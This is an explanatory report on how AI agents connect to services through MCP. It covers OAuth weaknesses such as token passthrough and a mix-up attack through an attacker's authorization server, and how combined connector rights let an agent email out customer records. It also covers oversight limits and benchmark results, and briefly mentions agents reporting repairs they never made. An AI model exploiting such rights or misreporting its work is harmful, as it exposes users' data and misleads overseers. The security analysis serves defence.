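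A server in the middle might also pass the client's token on to the next service. The specification forbids this, and requires a server to reject any token that was not issued for it. Without that second rule, a token for a weather server could give access to a ticket system that trusted the same issuer. When a server passes tokens on, the final service may also log the request under the wrong identity, and the client can bypass limits that the server in the middle was supposed to apply. The server must instead obtain a separate token for the next service. A server for the note-taking product Notion, for example, logs the user in to itself and then obtains its own Notion token. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 had a second login of this kind.

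These rules keep a token for one service from working at another. They do not stop an agent that legitimately holds a token for each service from reading from one and writing to the other.

### What the 2026 changes fix

The July 2026 version of MCP makes six changes to authorization. The most important is the issuer check in step 6, which guards against a mix-up attack. In this attack, a client might be connected to ten servers, one of which belongs to an attacker. The client starts a login with the attacker's authorization server, which redirects the browser to a legitimate one. The user sees a genuine login page and approves. The client receives a genuine code but treats it as coming from the attacker's server, so it sends the code there for exchange. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client also sends the secret to the attacker's server.

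With the new check, the client compares the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded, finds a mismatch and stops. The maintainers prioritised this problem because, as the Model Context Protocol release-candidate announcement notes, an MCP client normally connects to many servers. Those servers often belong to different owners. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes authorization relationships that may cross several systems and organisations.

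According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the check offers no protection when an honest authorization server leaves out its identifier. The current version only recommends that servers include it. A client must reject a response without the identifier if the server has advertised that it sends one, but otherwise the client proceeds. The maintainers expect a later version to require the identifier.

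Another change ties a client's registration to the authorization server that issued it. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a client may not reuse that registration elsewhere and must register again if a service moves to a different authorization server. The maintainers have also deprecated the open registration that the attacker used in the storage example, although older servers may still offer it. These changes make it harder for a stranger to obtain someone else's token, but they don't change what an agent can do with a token it obtained properly.

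### How servers handle credentials in practice

Authorization is optional in MCP, and many developers leave it out. Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live by sending each an MCP greeting.

| Protection | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because most of the open servers in a random sample the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. One was a real customer-management system that exposed more than 5,000 internal records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Its owner had meant it for internal use and had forgotten to add a login.

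Padilla found that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth in July 2026, compared with about 70% in the larger study (the sum of the first and third rows). Some of the servers without OAuth may still be protected by keys. Both populations seem to contain many short-lived experiments. Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Neither study covers servers on private networks, so the results apply only to internet-facing MCP servers. They are probably a poor guide to the large vendors' own connectors, which make up a small part of any such count.

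OAuth does not settle the matter either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 logins and confirmed at least one flaw in each, for a total of 325. In 81 cases the authorization server would accept a login without proper PKCE. But the 119 were left from an initial 2,428 after the researchers removed, among others, every server without open registration and 316 with strict company access controls, so better-defended servers were more likely to be excluded. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP relies on a standard that developers often implement badly, and MCP's own practices, especially open registration, have made that worse.

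A different weakness appears after login. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,137 servers and judged 2,846 (46.4%) insecure because authorization was missing, stored or reused without regard to who was calling. Among servers aimed at developers, the share was 52%. The typical server logs in once and uses that login for every later request. If a developer approves a server for a coding agent, a second agent or a stray script that can reach the same server gets the same access. This matters more for a server that a team shares over a network than for a local server that accepts input from only one client, because the local server has no second caller to confuse with the first.

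Credentials also leak from servers through carelessness. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), an automated analysis of the code of 10,655 servers, found passwords in plain text and leaked access tokens.

### Four approvals, one set of rights

Even if every login works and every token has sensible scopes, the combined rights can add up to something no one would have approved. The developer in the payments example might switch on four connectors over a few months.

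| Connector | Reason for approval | What its credential allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Read bug reports | Read and comment on any ticket the developer can open |
| Code | Propose repairs | Read private repositories and add branches |
| Customer database | Look up failed orders | Read any customer's record, through a key the team shares |
| Email | Send progress reports | Send a message to any address |

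One session now has all four sets of rights. It can read from the first three systems and write to the first, second and fourth, so it can move data between systems by seven routes. One of these routes goes from the customer database to any email address, and another goes from the private code to any email address. The developer, the database's owner and the email administrator approved the four connectors between them, but none of their approvals concerned exporting customer records.

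Users had no natural occasion to consider how an agent might combine its permissions, because each consent page describes a single service. The tokens also cannot express a rule against such combinations. In a similar case described in *Bounded Agents* (2026), a token that permits reading documents and sending email cannot prohibit its holder from emailing out what it found in the documents.

The union can also exceed the developer's own rights. The database key belongs to the team, so the agent may read records that the developer could not open with a personal login. The set of tools can also grow without new approval. GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and almost all hosts automatically enable new ones when a server adds them. If a server added a tool for deleting repositories, agents on those hosts would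 get it at once, although it would work only where the existing credential permitted deletion.

An agent can accumulate rights from several servers only if its host accepts more than one, and in 2025 most hosts did not. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that 65 of 341 clients, or 19.1%, allowed more than one connection at a time. That figure counts an abandoned hobby project the same as a product with millions of users, so it is a poor guide to how many people have agents with combined rights.

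Employees routinely hold combinations of permissions like this one. The developer could always have copied customer records into an email, and no manager ever approved that combination. Except where a shared key is involved, the agent adds no authority that the company had not already granted. But the company gave those rights to a person it had hired, who knows that customer records are confidential and would answer for sending them to a stranger. When the agent receives those rights, that knowledge and accountability do not come with them.

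### One approval for a whole company

Logging in to each server separately is tedious, and it leaves companies unable to apply one policy to everyone or to stop staff from connecting personal accounts to work tools. The maintainers address this with Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a stable extension that moves decisions about access to the company's identity provider, the system staff use to log in to their other work tools.

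An administrator chooses which MCP servers the company will allow and which groups of staff may use them. When an employee signs in to the host, the client obtains a signed statement from the identity provider vouching for the employee. The client presents this statement to the MCP server's authorization server, which returns an access token. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth*, connectors are then available to the employee without a browser redirect or consent page for each one. At launch, Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic had built it into Claude and Claude Code, and the supporting servers included those of Atlassian, Figma, Linear and Supabase.

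This is much better in several ways than what it replaces. Access follows the groups and roles that the company already maintains, one audit trail covers every connector, and staff have less reason to paste keys into files. The administrator is also the first person who can see the whole list of connectors, and so could notice that the same group should not have access to both the customer database and outgoing email.

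The drawback is that more agents will have more reach by default. According to the Model Context Protocol blog's announcement of the extension, the effort of individual authorization "keeps most of them switched off", where "them" refers to the available data and tools. That effort was a nuisance, but it was also a crude limit, since people tended to connect only what they wanted badly enough. In a hypothetical company with 2,000 staff and eight connectors, eight decisions by one administrator can create 16,000 connections on the first morning. Many of these will be for people who never need them, but even an unused connection adds to the actions that person's agent can take.

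Central control is probably safer if administrators assign connectors narrowly, by role, and riskier if they enable the full list for everybody to avoid support requests. The extension permits both. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* advertises "zero-touch connector setup", and that convenience encourages the second approach. In either case, the identity provider decides who may use which server, but not which servers may be active together in one session.

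### When nobody is at the browser

The maintainers' plans for server events would allow a customer's complaint to start the payments run automatically, possibly at three in the morning, when nobody is there to complete step 5. The Model Context Protocol roadmap acknowledges that authorization in MCP "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while the caller is increasingly an agent. That agent may run in the cloud, act for a user who is absent, or start sub-agents to do parts of the job.

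According to the roadmap, existing servers work around this with pasted API keys or long-lived refresh tokens, which let a client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Both let the agent keep working for as long as the credential lasts, based on a decision someone made long before.

Both also make it hard to tell who did what. An agent that uses a person's token impersonates that person, so a log entry showing that Maria deleted a branch could mean Maria or her agent. The alternative is delegation, in which the token identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent that uses it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this as the basic pattern. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the authorization server, which issues the delegation token. A standard for this exchange already exists, but *AI Identity* (2026) found that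 no widely deployed token format yet carried a delegation chain that a service could verify cryptographically.

Part of the obstacle is organisational. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the standards body behind OAuth, notes that the person who creates an agent is usually not the person who is allowed to issue credentials for the systems it will use. As a result, all the agents in an installation end up sharing a single credential, and the service cannot tell which agent took an action.

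Sub-agents make permissions harder to limit. Suppose the main agent may read tickets, read logs and issue refunds, and it starts a sub-agent to summarise the logs. The sub-agent only needs permission to read logs. OAuth can record that authority passed from the user to the agent to the sub-agent, but *Bounded Agents* points out that no part of the infrastructure calculates and enforces a smaller set of rights at each step. Whoever programs the main agent has to restrict the sub-agent's rights, and it is easier to pass on the same token.

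The maintainers are forming a working group on agent identity, which is meant to settle how an agent can reach a server under its own identity or one delegated by a user. Cloud workloads would prove their identity through their platform instead of a stored key. The group will also finish a specification called DPoP, which ties a token to a cryptographic key so that a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key. Ways to distinguish an interactive client from an unattended agent are under discussion but not yet in the plan. Most of the parts already exist, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft with contributors from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, likewise proposes applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols.

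Better identity systems will show which agent acted and for whom. Giving that agent only the rights it needs is harder, because someone has to know in advance what those are. In the payments run, the need for the customer database became clear only at step 3, when the agent found a customer number in the cloud logs. An agent with a narrow token could request a wider one at that point, but the developer would have to log in to grant it, and at three in the morning the agent would have to wait until the developer woke up.

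## What are agents connected to, and what are they used for?

The connectors people turn on determine which systems an agent can reach, and its credentials limit what it may do. No public record shows which connectors people turn on, so researchers have counted published servers and their downloads, while the makers of coding agents have analysed their own logs. The results conflict on whether connected agents still work mainly on software.

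### From reading to acting

The UK AI Security Institute study introduced earlier has the most detailed data on what agents' tools can do. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, an online catalogue of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars (which are similar to bookmarks), and entries that were not servers or did not clearly describe their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

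Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also classified each server by whether it gave access to a constrained environment, such as one company's API, or an unconstrained one, such as the web. It then matched each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations.

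People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool is for perception, reasoning or action, 78% on the broad type of work, and only 72% on whether an environment is constrained. The results for general-purpose tools are therefore less certain than those for action tools.

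As a proxy for use, Stein took monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers had download data. Over the whole period, the tools people published and the tools they downloaded were very different:

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
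| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (overlaps with the rows above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

MCP's original stated purpose was to bring data to assistants, but action tools, which change things, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes most of the change to general-purpose tools that operate a browser, such as Microsoft's Playwright server, or a whole computer.

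However, the 65% describes what installed servers allow agents to do, not what agents did. Download counts exist only for whole servers, so Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a server with twenty action tools and two that read adds twenty uses to one category and two to the other, even if the agent only ever reads. This method also gives more weight to servers with many tools.

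A few servers also dominate the counts. On NPM, the top 1% (13 servers) had 79% of all downloads, so one popular browser server, or one misclassified server, could shift the overall trend. Like the SDK totals, the counts miss most use of hosted servers, including the connectors in Claude's apps. Stein cautions that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what they use in routine work.

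Most action tools support occupations in which mistakes have moderate consequences, such as systems administration. Finance is the clearest exception. Stein counted 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. A small number of public servers manage medication, file taxes or navigate drones, but tools in high-stakes occupations tend to handle the less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Private servers may handle more consequential tasks than public ones do.

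Individual servers are usually narrow. In Stein's data, 84% have tools for only one of twelve broad types of work, and 74% serve only one group of occupations. An agent with wide reach therefore usually relies on several servers that its user has combined, as in the payments example. The main exception is a general-purpose server, such as one for a browser, which Stein's method still places in a single type of work. Downloads and listings don't show which servers people enable together, so we can't tell from them how common broad combinations are.

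### Why two counts disagree about software

Stein found that 67% of published tools were for software and other IT work. Seven months later, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reported that 85% of tools served other domains and concluded that MCP had "outgrown software development". If both figures measured the same thing, the share of tools for software and IT work would have fallen from 67% to 15% in seven months.

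Tang and colleagues collected server listings from 17 online marketplaces. They found 368,754 usable listings but only 124,267 distinct projects, because the same project often appeared in several places. They then used a program to extract 1,328,233 tools from the source code of projects written in any of seven common languages. The researchers had language models design a tree of categories that divides 18 domains into increasingly narrow branches. They placed 953,172 tools in 58,915 narrow groups, each for one capability, such as running a database query that the user supplies.

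| | Stein | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Projects | 19,388 | 124,267 |
| Tools | 177,436 | 1,328,233 |
| Source of tool descriptions | Mostly the project's introductory page | Source code |
| Minimum popularity | One GitHub star | None |
| Software category | All design and maintenance of IT systems | Software development only |
| Share in that category | 67% | 15% |

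The last two rows use different definitions of software, which probably explains most of the gap. Stein's category covers all IT systems, including search and security. Tang and colleagues treat Infrastructure, Data, Security, Web, Artificial Intelligence and Tooling as domains separate from Software Development. A tool that restarts a cloud server would count as software work in Stein's study but not in Tang's.

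A rough calculation from the second study's numbers supports this. Tang and colleagues break down 21,070 of their groups by domain. Software Development has 13% of these groups, close to its 15% share of tools. Adding the six other technical domains brings the total to 10,691 groups, or 51%. This counts groups rather than tools, and some of the data tools would not be IT work by Stein's definition. Still, a broader definition of software raises the share from about one-seventh to about half, most of the way to 67%.

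Stein's stricter filters could also matter, since the people who star projects on GitHub are largely developers and may favour tools for their own work. But filters can't account for the whole difference. If the two studies had used the same definition and the larger collection contained every tool in the smaller one, Stein's roughly 119,700 software tools would make up most of the 143,202 software tools in the larger collection. Only about 3% of the other 776,000 or so classified tools could then be for software, which is hard to believe of a protocol that developers adopted first.

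Tang and colleagues also drew on different sources from Stein. Six of their 17 marketplaces are Chinese and supplied 56% of the usable listings, while Stein relied on GitHub and one American catalogue. This difference may have had less effect than one would expect from the percentage, because the marketplaces largely list the same public projects. Tang and colleagues kept only listings that led to accessible source code, and each project appeared in about three listings on average.

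The date of collection is the easiest explanation to test, because a third study, *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026), compared GitHub projects created before and after 1 January 2026. The largest topic, general tooling for MCP itself, accounted for 47.2% of the earlier projects and 47.4% of the later ones. The study's topics don't match the categories in the other two studies, but if the software share had fallen from 67% to 15% over time, the topic shares should have changed far more than this.

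Both percentages describe published tools, so the difference between supply and use cannot explain the disagreement, though it does affect the conclusions they support. The supply of tools is much more varied than their use. Servers mainly for software work accounted for 90% of downloads in Stein's data and about 80% of uses on Smithery, which also counts servers hosted online. Tang and colleagues are right that an agent can find a tool for almost any office task, but they have no data on how often agents call those tools.

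### Two waves of new servers

Chidambaram and colleagues searched GitHub in June 2026 and found 148,919 distinct projects related to MCP. To remove toys and experiments, they kept active projects with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. That left 33,319. Two of the researchers examined a sample of 380 and judged 97% to be genuine.

New projects came in two waves, with 13.6% of the total created from February to April 2025 and 49.5% from January to June 2026. The monthly count peaked at 4,026 in March 2026. It then fell, probably in part because newer projects had not had time to collect enough stars or changes to pass the filter.

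Of these projects, 93.7% use MCP for another purpose, and few study, extend or secure the protocol itself. General tooling was by far the largest topic, followed by media, email, finance and databases. New niches can appear quickly. Projects about compliance with the European Union's AI Act went from 3 before 2026 to 307 afterwards.

The second wave followed MCP's move to the Agentic AI Foundation and the launch of an extension for interactive displays, but the researchers do not claim that either caused it. Coding agents may have contributed by making servers easier to write. Stein searched each project's first month of history for traces of AI help, such as a note crediting Claude Code with a change. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Claude was by far the most common assistant.

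The 62% counts every server with even a single trace of an agent, so it includes some on which an agent did very little. The method also misses code copied from a chat window. In a sample of 197 projects, it detected AI help in only 28% of those whose introductory pages a commercial detector judged to be AI-written. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but the rise is too steep to dismiss. Coding agents now help build the connectors that extend their own reach, and a missing connector is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024.

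### Large catalogues and small directories

Tang and colleagues found that 98.5% of tools had at least one alternative that did much the same job. For example, eighteen tools from different servers send email through Gmail. But nearly a quarter of the capabilities they identified, such as managing pronunciation dictionaries, had only one tool. Many of the projects have little visible following, with a median of one or two GitHub stars.

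A listing shows that someone published a server, but not that it works or that anyone uses it. On one marketplace, AgentForge, only 57 of 15,049 entries led to a usable code repository. On Smithery, 2,906 of 10,338 did. Some of the other entries may be good services whose owners keep the code private. Tang and colleagues leave out closed-source servers and those available only online, so their count probably misses many of large companies' connectors.

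The directories built into popular products are far smaller. Anthropic listed over 950 servers in Claude's directory in July 2026, less than 1% of the number of public projects Tang and colleagues found. The marketplace run by Cline, a maker of coding agents, had 199 entries, compared with 61,213 on the open marketplace Glama. A short directory probably matters more to most people than the full catalogue, because they can add a connector from it without searching GitHub or editing a configuration file.

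Anthropic now gives developers who have connectors in its directory a dashboard showing adoption and errors across Claude's products. Detailed records of connector use therefore exist, but each developer can see only a small part of them.

### What people ask coding agents to do

The companies that run the agents can observe actual requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes an analysis of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which other firms use to build their own agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance and several other fields each accounted for no more than a few percent.

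The 50% figure is much lower than the 90% in the download data. This is partly because NPM and PyPI are libraries for programmers, so almost everyone who installs a server from them is a programmer. Even 50% may be too high as a share of jobs, because an agent repairing code makes many small edits, each counted as a call.

The API data have a more serious gap for measuring reach, because Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into sessions. It can see one call that reads a database and another that sends an email, but often can't tell whether the same agent made both.

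Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of the company's own product, Claude Code, by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each transcript by the one activity that best described it. Over the whole period, 56% of sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code, or for directing other agents and automated processes. Another 17% were for operating software, 14% for planning or for understanding an existing system, and 13% for data analysis or prose.

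The mix changed considerably in those seven months:

| Main activity | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Analysing data and writing documents | About 10% | About 20% |

By April, about one session in five had a purpose other than software. Operating software, which includes deploying programs, configuring them and monitoring systems, is still technical work, but it often involves systems outside the repository that customers depend on. If both categories count as work beyond writing code, their combined share rose from roughly a quarter of sessions to two-fifths.

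These categories describe the kind of work, not the systems involved. An agent can analyse a spreadsheet on the user's laptop without any connector, while an agent fixing a bug may need five. The figures also exclude the least supervised runs, which a script or timer starts with nobody present. Anthropic describes these runs as a substantial share of activity.

New users may have caused some of the change, since the fastest-growing groups outside software were in management, sales and law. The model inferred users' occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and could do so in about 70% of sessions.

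### A coding agent for office work

OpenAI now promotes Codex for uses well beyond programming. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, about 20% of them "knowledge workers" who are not developers. This group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers and mainly used Codex to create reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts.

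Anthropic's product for this market, Claude Cowork, applies the kind of agent behind Claude Code to office tasks. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* says that people often use Codex alongside Cowork and Claude Code, but it gives no figures. If that is right, one company's logs can miss much of what a person delegates to agents.

Codex use among non-developers has grown quickly, partly because it started from a very small base. According to OpenAI, the number of non-developers using Codex after August 2025 rose 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on company accounts. But *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid outside academics, found that among everyone who used either ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks, fewer than 1% of individual users and 17.3% of users in organisations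 had used Codex. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) also reports that software is still the core use of Codex.

At OpenAI, almost every active employee used Codex each week. The legal and recruiting teams barely used it in January 2026, but by early April it produced about 20% of the text those teams got from OpenAI's tools, and within another month about 75%. In outside organisations, the average legal worker got only 1.9% of such text from Codex.

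Johnston and colleagues argue that differences this large between groups with access to the same product cannot come from the model alone. They point to access to the relevant files and systems, along with managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the results. This is some evidence that connections affect how widely people use an agent, but it is weak because OpenAI's staff also have unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who build the product. The comparison does not separate the effect of connectors from the effect of free usage.

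Even in Codex, many turns use no external tools. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. The researchers call tool use an imperfect measure of how independently an agent acts, since a simple question may trigger a search and a long job may need few tools.

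### How long agents work alone

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that figure hardly changed in the months before Anthropic published its study in February 2026. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. It then fell somewhat, possibly because many new users had joined and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

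The increase was gradual and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. People also seem to give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so many were evidently still watching the agent even though they had stopped checking every action in advance.

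Users' requests have become much larger. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task given to Codex. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. They measure only the size of the request. An agent may finish an eight-hour task in far less time, or may fail at it.

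The same study found that on one day in June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for a total of 2.5 hours. For employees at the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Outside the company, roughly two-thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied. In mid-2026, only a small group of users had agents doing extensive unattended work.

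Agents that companies build for their own operations often have much tighter limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

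The survey predates the second wave of MCP projects and draws heavily on the researchers' professional networks. It also covers agents for many purposes, especially finance and corporate services, so it does not measure how people use Claude Code or Codex. But the contrast with coding agents is smaller than it first seems, because Claude Code also ordinarily ran for a fairly short time between human instructions. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, though sometimes more than 100, and an action in one study may not equal a step in the other.

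The clearer difference is who sets the limits. A Claude Code user can turn off approvals at any time. In 16 of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues examined through interviews, the builders had fixed the agent's path beforehand with predefined workflows. One agent that investigated technical faults could read the production systems and write a report, but an engineer had to make any change. Another team let its agent explore freely, but only in a sealed test environment, and its work had to pass automated checks before reaching the live system.

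## How well do agents complete tasks that span several systems?

An agent is an operator only to the extent that it can finish work in the systems it reaches. An agent with access to a customer database, a ticket system and email may still look up the wrong customer, stop halfway or report a repair it never made. Researchers measure task completion with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a fixed method.

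Some well-known MCP benchmarks barely test work across systems. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that 90% of the tasks in MCP-Universe involve only one application and that MCPMark has no cross-application tasks. MCP-Atlas, the Tool Decathlon (usually called Toolathlon) and AutomationBench are more useful here because most of their tasks need at least two applications.

### Finding an answer in several places

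*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. It describes 1,000 tasks that experts wrote for 36 real servers with 220 tools. Nearly all (98.6%) need two or more servers, and the prompts never name a server or a tool. The agent sees about 15 tools per task and needs about four. The others are distractors, chosen because they look plausible.

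In a sample task published by Scale AI, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of their own advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. The paper is in a public archive and the campaigns are in a Notion database, which the request doesn't mention. OpenAI's GPT-5 located both and found that three campaigns tied for first place. GLM 4.5, an open Chinese model, found the paper but searched for the campaigns in a store of data about construction companies, then told the user that it couldn't find them.

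To score an answer, Scale AI splits the correct answer into separate factual claims, five in this case. A second language model acts as judge and gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. The average is called coverage, and a task passes if

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n ≥ 0.75

where s is the score for each of the n claims. GLM 4.5 got 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, for a coverage of 0.4, and failed. An answer with four of the five claims would have passed with 0.8, so a "pass" can leave out something the user asked for.

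The judge receives only the agent's final answer, so MCP-Atlas measures how well agents find and combine information but provides little evidence of whether they can change records correctly.

Claude Opus 4.5 once led with 62.3% under Scale AI's older scoring method. In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the judge, allowed retries after temporary tool errors, and replaced the 20-turn limit with a budget of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 now scores 69.8%, so the new method accounts for 7.5 points of the apparent progress since then. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now leads with 88.1%, but it is effectively tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% because each score has a margin of error of about two points. Scale AI lists no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

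The reasons for failure have changed too. Bandi and colleagues used software to diagnose about 6,900 failures by 20 models and attributed only 36.7% to tool calls, such as a wrong tool or a malformed argument. The rest were failures of understanding or judgment. Stopping too early explained between 36% and 43% of failures in Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but less than 4% in the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In those two newer models, the share caused by mistakes in combining the evidence rose to 20% and 25%. Because the total number of failures is shrinking, this rise doesn't mean that newer models combine evidence worse. The results suggest that most agents can now operate the connectors, and that the harder part is working out what the results mean together.

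### Leaving every record correct

Toolathlon has 108 tasks across 32 applications, with 604 tools, most of them from MCP servers. One task is to collect students' homework from email, run each program, and enter a grade in the course system, using only the latest submission from anyone who sent several. A script written for each task checks whether the agent completed it by inspecting the final state of the systems, without a language model as judge.

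Li and colleagues ran each model three times. In October 2025 the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 38.6% of runs. It completed 51.9% of the tasks at least once but only 20.4% all three times. If every task had been equally hard, with a 38.6% chance of success on each run, it would have completed about 77% at least once and 6% all three times. Instead, it could do about a fifth of the tasks reliably, about half not at all, and the rest only sometimes. A company deciding what to delegate needs to know which of these groups a task belongs to, and an average success rate doesn't show that.

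Longer tasks were not always harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both did better on the third of tasks that took the most turns than on the middle third. Li and colleagues suspect that models often failed because they stopped before exploring enough.

By June 2026 the top score had risen considerably. Agentpedia's *Claude Fable 5*, a guide based on Anthropic's documents, reports 61.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 59.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

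*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is stricter and has more recent results. Its maker, Zapier, sells software that links business applications, and the tasks are based on workflows that Zapier's customers run. The applications are simulated and the agent calls their APIs directly instead of using MCP, so the scores measure a model's competence across systems, not the quality of any connector.

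One task from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* begins with a message that the Meridian Corp Platform Deal has closed. The agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team, following a policy it must find in an inbox.

| Where | What the agent finds | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Three deals with similar names, of which the right one is worth €120,000 | Updating Meridian Solutions or Meridian Corporation |
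| Exchange-rate sheet | A rate of 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January | Using the old rate instead of €120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000 |
| Account sheet | "Mid-Market" from December and "Enterprise" from January | Using the old tier and notifying the wrong team |
| Inbox | The policy, which adds a support team if the account has a serious open case | Missing a case filed under the parent company |

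An agent completes the task only if it passes all six checks: the right deal must be marked as won, two teams must have received an email with the correct details, and three other teams must have received nothing. The last three checks stop an agent from passing by emailing everybody. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, it would complete the task only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time.

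Scores under this rule began very low, with Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief* recording a top score of 9.9%, for Claude Opus 4.7, on 21 April 2026. Google's Gemini 4 models now lead in five of the six business areas, with 68% in both marketing and operations, 65% in finance, 59% in sales and 46% in support. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads in human resources with 43%. Claude Fable 5.2 is not among the top two in any area.

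Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs the same tasks with partial credit in *AutomationBench-AA*, which scores the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking a rule. In July 2026 the best score was 48.6%, for Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current leader is Gemini 4 Neon, with 79.3%. It completes 94% of the objectives if violations are ignored, so much of its remaining shortfall comes from breaking rules, such as by notifying a team that the policy excluded.

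| Test | What counts as success | Early top score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | An answer with at least 75% of the required facts | 62.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 (older scoring method) | 88.1%, Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Toolathlon | The correct final state in every system | 38.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.7%, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| AutomationBench | Every check passed | 9.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% to 68%, depending on the business area |
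| AutomationBench-AA | Share of objectives met without a violation | 48.6%, Claude Fable 5 | 79.3%, Gemini 4 Neon |

Agents have improved so quickly that scores from 2025 are out of date, but results still depend heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5 scores 83.3% on MCP-Atlas, 61.7% on Toolathlon and 48.6% on AutomationBench-AA. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it reached only 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes whole projects of remote work. That index covers different kinds of work, so the use of several systems doesn't fully explain the lower score. Still, the MCP-Atlas score would be far too optimistic as a measure of general competence.

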